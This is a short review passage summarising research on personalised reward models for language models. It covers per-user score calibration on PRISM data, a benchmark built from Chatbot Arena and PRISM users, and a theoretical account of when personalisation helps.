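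Personal data can help with the narrower problem that people use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusted a reward model's scores to each PRISM participant by stretching and shifting the scale, relying less on a person's own ratings when they had given few. This reduced the typical error in predicting ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Accuracy at predicting which completion someone preferred stayed at 68.3%, because stretching and shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the scores. Raj also checked whether demographics could replace personal data. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to how people used the scale, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in their baseline scores.

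*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) offers a more demanding benchmark. It includes 131 real users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, and reserves half of them for testing, so a model must adapt to people absent from its training data. The benchmark includes only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This filter makes personal differences easier to find, but a gain on the benchmark could overstate the benefit on ordinary prompts.

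*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) tries to explain why some researchers find benefits from personalisation while others, such as Rezk and colleagues in 2025, find that ordinary models often do as well or better. It argues on theoretical grounds that, for personalisation to work, the people in the training data must differ in every respect that could change which completion is best. If they all had the same preference about length, the model couldn't learn from their choices to separate that preference from the others they share, and it would struggle to adapt to a new user who wanted shorter answers.
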